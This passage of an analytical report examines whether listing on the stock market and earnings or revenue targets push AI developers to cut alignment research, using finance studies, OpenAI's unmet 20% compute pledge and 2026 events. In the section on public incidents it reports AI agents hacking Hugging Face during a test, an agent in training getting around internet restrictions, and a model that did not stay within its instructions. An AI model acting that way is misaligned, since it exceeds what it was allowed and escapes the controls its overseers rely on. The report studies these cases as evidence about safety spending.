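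An early draft, *Do publicly-traded firms invest myopically?* (2018), compares listed and private companies using tax returns for 2004 to 2014 from companies with assets between $1 million and $1 billion. To make the groups comparable, it weights the companies so that both groups have a similar mix of sizes within each industry. For instance, if large companies were common among listed firms but rare among private ones, each large private company would count for more in the average.

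Listed companies' lead in research was smaller when shareholders put more pressure on earnings, but it did not disappear. The smaller lead fits Terry's finding that companies cut research to reach their forecasts. A private company might spend $40 million a year on research, then list, raise money and increase its budget to $60 million. If it later cut $2.5 million to reach a forecast, it would still spend $17.5 million more than before it listed.

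The two studies also disagree about physical investment. Asker and colleagues found a large gap between listed and private companies, while Feldman and colleagues found little difference. Neither pattern is what we would expect if earnings targets were the main difference between the two groups. Cutting research raises current profit far more than cutting spending on machines does, so listed companies should fall furthest behind on research. Instead, they invest more in research than private companies do, probably because a listing makes it easier to raise money.

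Access to money seemed to matter in the natural gas industry. Gilje and Taillard (2016), in *Do Private Firms Invest Differently than Public Firms?*, studied 74,670 drilling projects and found that private companies responded less than listed ones when opportunities improved. The private companies adjusted their drilling where it was cheap, but when new opportunities needed a lot of capital, they sold the projects to listed companies. AI development also needs a lot of capital. Anthropic has committed about $895 billion to computing and infrastructure, of which about $70 billion is due within a year, according to Anews. The $70 billion is slightly more than four times its revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

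After an initial public offering (IPO), companies also raised the share of investment they devoted to research by an average of 17 percentage points, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Public and Private Firms Invest Differently?* (2018), a summary by three of the researchers. The share fell sharply when companies left the stock market. The 17-point estimate may be too high, since the summary put listed companies' lead over private ones in research share at 11 points, but the published paper put it at 7.4.

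The researchers caution that listing may not have caused the change. A company that already plans to expand its research has good reason to raise money by listing. If that explains the 17 points, listing would not lead a developer without such plans to do more research.

### Research after a listing may be less original

A company can spend more on research and still produce less original work. In *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, Bernstein (2015) compared companies that completed an IPO with companies that filed for one but withdrew and stayed private. Both groups had wanted to go public, so they were at a similar stage. But companies may withdraw because their prospects have worsened, which would bias a simple comparison of the two groups.

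Bernstein therefore used movements in the Nasdaq share index during the two months after each company filed for an IPO. Suppose two similar software companies file six months apart. The first company lists after the index rises, but the second withdraws its filing after the index falls. The fall has nothing to do with the quality of the second company's research, so a later difference between the two companies is more likely to come from the listing.

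The quality of companies' own innovation fell by about 40% after they listed, according to Andrews (2013), who reported on the study of nearly 2,000 companies for Stanford's business school. The number of patents did not change, as Asker and colleagues note, but other patents cited the new ones less often. A falling stock index could also have made it harder for companies that withdrew their plans to list to raise money privately. If that held back their research, the estimate would understate the harm from listing.

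Skilled inventors left after their companies went public, and those who stayed became less productive. But the listed companies also hired new inventors and bought innovations from outside. In an earlier summary, *IPOs and Innovation*, Bernstein (2012) explained that theory alone cannot predict the overall effect, because going public brings in money but also exposes companies to market pressure and may lead employees to leave.

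Departures could matter a lot at an AI developer. The Paypers reported that Anthropic's listing was likely to make thousands of its current and former employees millionaires on paper. If experienced alignment researchers left, the company could hire replacements and report the same research budget while the work got worse. This is a guess based on evidence from companies that patent their inventions, and researchers who joined Anthropic because of its mission may be less likely to leave.

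### Targets for a company without profits

Investors who cannot judge a company by its profit look at other things, such as revenue growth, the number of users, or the date of its next product. OpenAI told investors in October 2026 that its annualised revenue had reached $50 billion and would reach $70 billion by the end of the year, according to one of the sources for a Reuters report cited by The Paypers. OpenAI declined to comment.

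Annualised revenue is usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so an extra $100 million of sales in December would add $1.2 billion to the annualised figure. OpenAI was reportedly seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion, or 25 times its annualised revenue. At that multiple, the extra $100 million would raise the valuation by $30 billion. Investors would presumably look at more than one month, but a manager who is about to raise money still has a strong reason to make the latest month look good.

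Cutting research does not directly raise revenue. A manager with a revenue target has more reason to move people and computers from research to products, which need not reduce total spending. Suppose a developer has a fixed supply of computing power for the quarter and has set aside 5% of it for alignment research. If customers would pay $50 million to use that 5%, selling it raises revenue by $50 million while the developer's computing bill stays the same, so the cut to alignment research would not show up in its total spending.

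A launch date can have a similar effect. If a new model will bring in $100 million a week, launching it two weeks before the end of the quarter instead of two weeks after adds $200 million to that quarter's revenue. If the company launches four weeks earlier by shortening its safety tests, it may save very little money, and the change would probably not appear in its accounts.

Lower prices are harder to interpret. OpenAI cut the prices of its cheaper models and said the cuts had increased usage. The cuts could be an attempt to improve usage figures before a funding round, or they could be the kind of investment in future customers that Stein had in mind.

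There is some evidence that companies distort their behaviour to raise sales quickly. For example, soup makers increased promotions at the end of the financial quarter, and Asker and colleagues cite Roychowdhury's finding that companies offer discounts to boost sales. But the goal in both cases was to raise earnings. Terry, Bushee, and Edmans and colleagues also studied earnings targets, so we can't infer from their results how often a loss-making company takes resources from research to reach a revenue target.

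For OpenAI, the argument is therefore an analogy. Stein's reasoning should apply to any figure that investors use to predict a company's future and that managers can inflate by sacrificing later results. Annualised revenue seems to be such a figure. The analogy is weaker for research cuts, because investors in a loss-making developer are largely paying for technology it has yet to build. A visible cut in research could lower the valuation that the manager was trying to raise. It is less clear whether investors would react the same way to a cut in alignment research.

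### Founders who control the votes

Anthropic's founders are better protected from shareholders than most executives are. According to Reuters, the seven co-founders jointly control one share that carries 50.1% of the votes on important matters, including the election of some directors. Terry found that executives were more likely to leave after narrowly missing a forecast. That risk should be much lower for founders whom outside shareholders cannot outvote, and a takeover without their consent would be close to impossible.

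On the day of the listing, chief executive Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to make its systems safe and would "not bend to either business or political pressure". But Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as playing down Anthropic's willingness to bear real costs for safety, and as saying that it will slow development only if the rest of the industry does. Voting control allows the founders to accept a missed forecast to protect research, but doesn't require them to.

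The founders may still care about the share price, because they can sell shares. They sold more than 23 million in the IPO, worth about $1.9 billion at $83 each. Their combined stake was worth nearly $150 billion at that price, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026), so they sold roughly 1.3% of it.

If the founders sold that fraction regularly, π in Stein's formula would be 1.3%. With r at 10% and α₀ at one half, as in the earlier example, they would turn down projects returning less than about 19%. If investors put a weight of only 0.1 on current earnings, that cutoff would be about 13%. Stein expected a low weight at young companies, but investors did react to Anthropic's finances. Prospective buyers valued it at up to $2 trillion in early October, then lowered their estimate to between $1.4 trillion and $1.5 trillion after a company briefing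 later that month. AI shares were also falling that autumn, so the briefing may explain only part of the drop.

Short-term shareholders are unlikely to have much direct influence at first, because the IPO shares represented only about 5.8% of Anthropic. Bushee found more research cuts where fast-trading institutions owned an extremely high proportion of the shares, and they could not reach that level by buying IPO shares alone. Index funds, which rarely trade, were also expected to buy up to 30% of the IPO shares by the end of the year. Ownership could change as employees and early investors sell.

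Companies usually bar insiders from selling shares for several months after an IPO. When the restriction ends, many employees and executives can sell at once. If this affects managers as vesting did in the study by Edmans and colleagues, a newly listed developer is most likely to cut investment in that quarter.

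## Is alignment research the kind of spending that gets cut?

Alignment research has most of the features that make ordinary research tempting to cut, but at a large listed company it is probably too small to decide whether earnings reach a target. A developer can gain more by giving the researchers' computing time to products, and outsiders would struggle to see this in its accounts. The best-documented case is at OpenAI, which in 2023 promised a fifth of its computing power to alignment but delivered far less, according to people who knew the alignment team's work. OpenAI was private and had no public earnings target, so the case is not evidence that earnings targets cause such cuts.

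### Salaries and chips

Companies subtract alignment researchers' pay from profit immediately, as they do with other research spending. But cancelling an experiment doesn't stop depreciation on the chips a developer owns, which can do other work when the experiment ends.

Suppose an alignment team costs $25 million a year in pay and $10 million in electricity, and uses chips that cost $400 million and last five years. In the accounts, the team costs $115 million a year, including $80 million of depreciation on the chips. The table shows what the company gains if it closes the team and either leaves the chips idle or rents them to customers for $150 million.

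| Change in annual profit before tax | Chips left idle | Chips rented out |
|---|---|---|
| Pay saved | $25 million | $25 million |
| Electricity saved | $10 million | None |
| Depreciation saved | None | None |
| New revenue | None | $150 million |
| Total | $35 million | $175 million |

Closing the team saves less than a third of its apparent cost. Most of the incentive to close it comes from what customers would pay for the chips it uses. A manager can also reassign the chips but keep the researchers, who then have less computing power.

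Long contracts have the same effect as ownership. Alphabet has $924.4 billion of purchase commitments for things such as chips, servers and electricity (Rijo, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, 2026), and it will owe that money whichever team uses the computers. Customer demand is also strong. Revenue at Google Cloud, which rents computing power to other companies, rose 103% to $30.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (TheWrap, *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter*, 2026).

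### Work that pays off late or benefits other people

Some alignment research improves products straight away. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers. Alignment researchers helped develop this technique, which makes chatbots more useful to customers. A manager who needs revenue this quarter has good reason to keep paying for such research.

Other alignment work does not yet improve any product. In December 2023, OpenAI's alignment team published experiments in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one. The team wanted to learn how people might control systems more capable than themselves. If the method works, most of the benefit will come when such systems exist.

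Pressure for current results should hurt the second kind much more. In the earlier example from Stein's model, a manager demanded a 23% return on projects when the company needed only 10%. If she applied that rate to longer projects, she would value a $1 million benefit due in one year at $813,000, instead of the $909,000 it is worth at the company's 10%. She would value the same benefit due in ten years at $126,000 instead of $386,000. She would undervalue the first project by about a tenth and the second by two-thirds.

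A developer could therefore keep its alignment budget steady while moving the money from distant problems to current products, and the change wouldn't show even if the developer published the total.

### What outsiders can see

Investors can't find alignment spending in Alphabet's income statement. Alphabet's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the second quarter reports research and development as one figure, $18.2 billion. The company divides most of its results between Google Services, Google Cloud and smaller businesses, but leaves some shared AI research costs out of all three, including staff and computing for its general AI models. If Alphabet moved $100 million of computing from alignment to Cloud customers, the cost would shift from one line to another within $79 billion of quarterly costs.

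Investors could punish the research cuts that Tong and Zhang studied because the companies had published their research spending. They couldn't react in the same way to a cut in alignment research that nobody announced, so alignment research is a good example of the hidden investment in Stein's model.

Outsiders do learn of some of the failures. According to Rijo, Alphabet warned in its third-quarter filing that its AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, have sometimes done things in testing that nobody asked for. Such failures could cost shareholders money, so a patient manager has a business reason to pay for research that prevents them. But investors have little way to tell whether a year without a serious failure was due to good research or luck.

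### What one cent costs at Alphabet

The second-quarter filing gives the figures needed to work out how large a cut would have to be to matter:

| Alphabet, second quarter of 2026 | |
|---|---|
| Shares, including those it may have to issue | 12,309 million |
| Profit after tax needed for one cent of EPS | $123 million |
| Tax rate | 19.1% |
| Profit before tax needed for one cent of EPS | $152 million |
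| The same amount as a share of research spending | 0.8% |

The third-quarter results imply almost the same number of shares, about 12.3 billion. Alphabet earned $26.17 billion, or $2.12 per share, according to the Associated Press' *Google misses revenue expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading* (2026).

Few figures exist on the size of alignment teams, and fewer on their cost. OpenAI's team had about 25 people when the company disbanded it in May 2024 (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). If each person cost $1 million a year, a high guess for that time, the team cost about $6 million a quarter. Closing a team that size would raise Alphabet's quarterly EPS by 0.04 cents. Because companies report EPS to the nearest cent, the saving would change the published figure about one time in 25. To gain a full cent from pay alone, Alphabet would have to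 stop paying about 600 such researchers for the quarter.

Real misses can also be far larger than a cent. In the third quarter of 2026, analysts expected Alphabet to earn around $3.01 per share. Alphabet reported $2.12, which included an $8.7 billion loss on investments in other companies, and the Associated Press could not immediately tell whether the two figures were comparable. TheWrap reported earnings of $2.67 without one-time items. If that is the right comparison, Alphabet was 34 cents short. It would have needed another $5.2 billion in pre-tax profit to meet the forecast, equal to 28% of its total research spending in the previous quarter.

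The shares fell about 9% within an hour of the market closing, which took roughly $350 billion off the company's value. Managers have reason to avoid a fall like that, but investors were also worried about AI spending, and no cut to an alignment team could have prevented this one.

### When computing makes the budget large

The answer changes if a developer gives alignment a substantial share of its computing power. Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on computing and infrastructure in 2025, and about $70 billion of its commitments fall due within a year. With roughly 13.4 billion shares of stock, one cent of its earnings per share is about $134 million. The table applies three possible percentages for alignment to both amounts, ignoring tax. The first two rows use the range that OpenAI's team reportedly received, and the last uses the percentage it was promised. None is an estimate of what Anthropic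 provides.

| Share of computing used for alignment | Quarterly cost per share at 2025 spending | Quarterly cost per share at $70 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.14 cents | 1.3 cents |
| 2% | 0.27 cents | 2.6 cents |
| 20% | 2.7 cents | 26 cents |

With computing spending at $70 billion a year, even 1% of it would be worth more than a cent per share each quarter. A developer that gave alignment 20% of its computing could avoid many narrow misses of its earnings target by cutting that budget.

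Anthropic couldn't gain those cents just by cancelling experiments, because it has already committed to pay for the computing time. It would have to sell that time to customers. That takes longer than freezing a travel budget, but a developer whose customers are already waiting for capacity could do it within a quarter.

### How a small budget can still shrink

A manager who needs $304 million to raise Alphabet's earnings by two cents a share would not start with an alignment team that costs $6 million a quarter. She might ask every research team to cut its spending by 1.7%, which would save the full amount. The alignment team would then lose about $100,000 without being singled out.

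But equal cuts are unlikely. If she protects the three-quarters of research that supports products due soon, the remaining quarter has to shrink by 6.7%. Hiring freezes can also hit small teams hard. A team of 25 that cannot replace three people who leave has lost 12% of its staff, while a division of 5,000 can reassign people to fill gaps.

Alignment research may also look unproductive to managers deciding what to cut. *Innovation under Pressure* found that companies short of money tended to spare research with a good record of producing patents and cut research with a poor one. Research on how to control systems that don't exist yet may produce neither patents nor revenue, so a manager who used that kind of measure would make it one of the first things to cut.

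On the other hand, protecting a small team is cheap. A manager who fears bad publicity or the resignation of well-known researchers may decide that saving $100,000 isn't worth the risk. In the studies of injuries and pollution, companies also seemed to cut less where harm would have consequences for them. The size of the budget therefore makes a deliberate cut to meet an earnings target unlikely, but we can't infer from it how the team would fare if the company cut spending across the board.

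### OpenAI's promise of 20%

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023 and gave it four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It said it was dedicating "20% of the compute [computing power] we've secured to date" to the team's work, according to a copy of the announcement on the reference site Longterm Wiki.

Six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it never received anything close to that. OpenAI reviewed its computing budget every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra capacity between reviews. Managers routinely refused the team's requests. The newsletter Tech Brew, summarising a New Yorker investigation in April 2026, puts the team's share of computing capacity at around 1% to 2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware.

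The promise was vague enough to make even this hard to judge. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%, and gave several possible readings. Suppose the computers that OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could supply 100 units of computing a year:

| Reading of the promise | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
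| 5% every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| 1% for three years, then the rest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 20 |

Under the last interpretation, a team that received 1% in its first year was on schedule. But OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its members after ten months, before the fourth year.

The promise also covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's total had later grown fivefold, 20% of the original amount would have been 4% of the new total. The reported share of 1% to 2% could therefore be a somewhat larger fraction of what OpenAI had promised than it appears, depending on when people measured it and against what. It would still fall short of the promise unless the total had grown at least tenfold.

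When Jan Leike, who had led the team with OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. His account fits the idea that managers sacrifice long-term benefits for current sales.

Office politics may have mattered as much. In November 2023, Sutskever voted to remove chief executive Sam Altman, who soon returned. Five of Kahn's sources said computing power became harder to get after that. Sources also said the team had lost the one person with enough influence to argue for its share. Another source said the problems had been there from the start, which would make the boardroom dispute a less likely cause.

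All of these sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. The sources agree that the team received far less than 20%, but their accounts are much weaker evidence about why. Nobody has published the dates of the refused requests, which might have shown whether managers refused more of them before a product launch or while OpenAI was raising money.

The figures are also from 2023 and 2024. OpenAI is much larger now, so that team's size and share of computing power are poor guides to what the company spends on alignment in late 2026.

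### Less time for testing

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to check its newest models for dangerous abilities, after allowing several months for earlier ones. People familiar with the tests blamed competition. OpenAI said it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation.

A study of spending would miss a change like this, as in the earlier launch-date example. But the number of days is a crude measure of how well a company tests. If software can run in an afternoon what used to take a person two weeks, a shorter test may be just as thorough. A shorter test is more worrying if testers run out of time to follow up a strange result, because automation doesn't remove the need to understand what the tests find.

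Competition could explain what this report describes at least as well as pressure from investors could. A developer that hears that a rival is launching next week has reason to hurry even if its founders own every share.

### Costly steps after public incidents

Developers gave up a good deal for safety in 2026. According to a headline on Fortune's *OpenAI* page, OpenAI said in August that it had paused AI training for two weeks after the hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI's own agents had carried out the attack during a test. In September it announced a broader pause after an agent in training had got around its internet restrictions. The Wall Street Journal reported the same month that OpenAI had shelved the public release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because in internal tests it did not reliably stay within the limits of its instructions. Anthropic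 moved about 150 engineers to security, reliability and privacy work.

These steps were probably expensive. OpenAI's annualised revenue was $50 billion in October, or about $960 million a week. If a two-week pause delayed a model that would have raised revenue by 5%, OpenAI lost about $96 million in sales, nearly four times the assumed annual pay of the Superalignment team. Shelving a finished model could cost far more.

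They are good evidence against the view that developers will never give up revenue for safety. They are weaker evidence on whether developers make short-sighted cuts to research, because a short-sighted manager would also have paused training after the Hugging Face attack. By then the harm was public, and another attack could have driven customers away within weeks. A company that responds to visible harm in this way may still have neglected alignment research for years beforehand.

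OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is the strongest counterexample, because internal tests had found the problem before the public could use the model. But OpenAI made that decision after a summer of incidents involving its agents, when another failure would have been especially damaging. The model might also have harmed its first users, so the benefit of holding it back would have come soon.

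Anthropic's transfer of engineers is harder to interpret. Security, reliability and privacy matter to current customers and mostly aren't alignment research. If the engineers came from product teams, the company gave up new features to make its systems safer. If some came from long-term safety research, the transfer would have cut the kind of work this report is about.

A better test would be how developers spend when the public isn't watching. If OpenAI still paid for safeguards and long-term research a year after press coverage stopped, in a quarter when it badly needed revenue, that would be good evidence that it does not behave as Stein's model predicts.

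### Competition, harm to others and disagreement

A developer may spend too little on alignment for society's good without being short-sighted. At least three other explanations are possible.

A company might turn down alignment research because other people would bear most of the harm from an accident. Suppose a research project costs $10 million and lowers the chance of a serious accident by one percentage point. The accident would cost the company $600 million and everyone else $6 billion. On average, the project saves the company $6 million and other people $60 million. A patient manager who cared only about her shareholders would turn it down. If courts made the company pay another $900 million after an accident, the project would save it $15 million on average, and she would approve it. Impatience could explain a rejection only in this second case.

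This problem may be worse for alignment than for ordinary research. In the earlier example based on Terry's model, other people gained 30 cents for every dollar the company earned from research, whereas here they gain $10 for every dollar the company saves. The numbers are invented, but an accident large enough to bankrupt a developer could cost the public far more than the developer could pay.

Competition can also make a cut profitable in the long run. If customers who switch to a rival seldom return, a company that spends an extra month on tests may lose them for years. Skipping those tests might then raise the company's value, even if every developer would prefer that they all tested for longer. Investors could intensify the competition by rewarding whichever company is ahead, so its effects may be hard to separate from those of shareholder pressure.

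Managers may also doubt that the research works. After Leike resigned, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, outlined an approach that relied more on testing the models under development than on theories about controlling future ones. Altman later said in an interview that his "vibes" did not fit much of traditional AI safety work, according to Tech Brew. If he thinks a research programme is a poor use of computers, closing it is like cancelling the project in the earlier example, which cost $2.5 million and returned $1.5 million. He may be wrong about the programme's value, but that is different from cutting research he believes is good to improve this quarter's results.

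Disagreement is also a convenient excuse, because a manager who wants the chips for products can say she has lost confidence in the research, and outsiders can't easily check. Knowing where the resources went would help, since disagreement is the more plausible explanation if she moved them to other alignment work, and less plausible if she moved them to a product launch.

### Records that could separate the explanations

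Each explanation predicts a different pattern in when and where alignment work shrinks:

| Explanation | When alignment work should shrink | Records needed |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted pressure | Before results, funding rounds and executives' share sales | Weekly staff and computing time for each team |
| Competition | When a rival launches or is about to | Start and end dates of safety tests, and rivals' launch dates |
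| Harm to others | Always low, but rising when developers become liable for more harm | Budgets before and after a change in the law |
| Disagreement | After disappointing results or a change of research leaders | Where the staff and computers went |

Developers may launch products just before the end of a quarter, so a fall in safety work then could be due to either the launch or pressure to meet an earnings target. The dates when executives' equity vests would be more useful, as they were for Edmans and colleagues, because boards usually set them years earlier, without knowing when a rival would launch.

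Company-wide totals would probably not be enough, even if developers published them. Six developers over five years would give only 120 company-quarters, compared with 26,724 in the study by Edmans and colleagues. Records of individual decisions would give many more observations. Suppose managers normally refuse 30% of an alignment team's requests for extra computing power, but 40% in the last month of a quarter. If the decisions are independent, a researcher would need about 180 requests from last months and 180 from other months for the expected gap to equal two standard errors. A team making 15 requests a month would make 180 last-month requests in three years.

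Even these records could understate the pressure, because researchers who expect a refusal at the end of a quarter may wait or stop asking. Comparing the team's plans at the start of each quarter with what it ran could help reveal requests that were never made.
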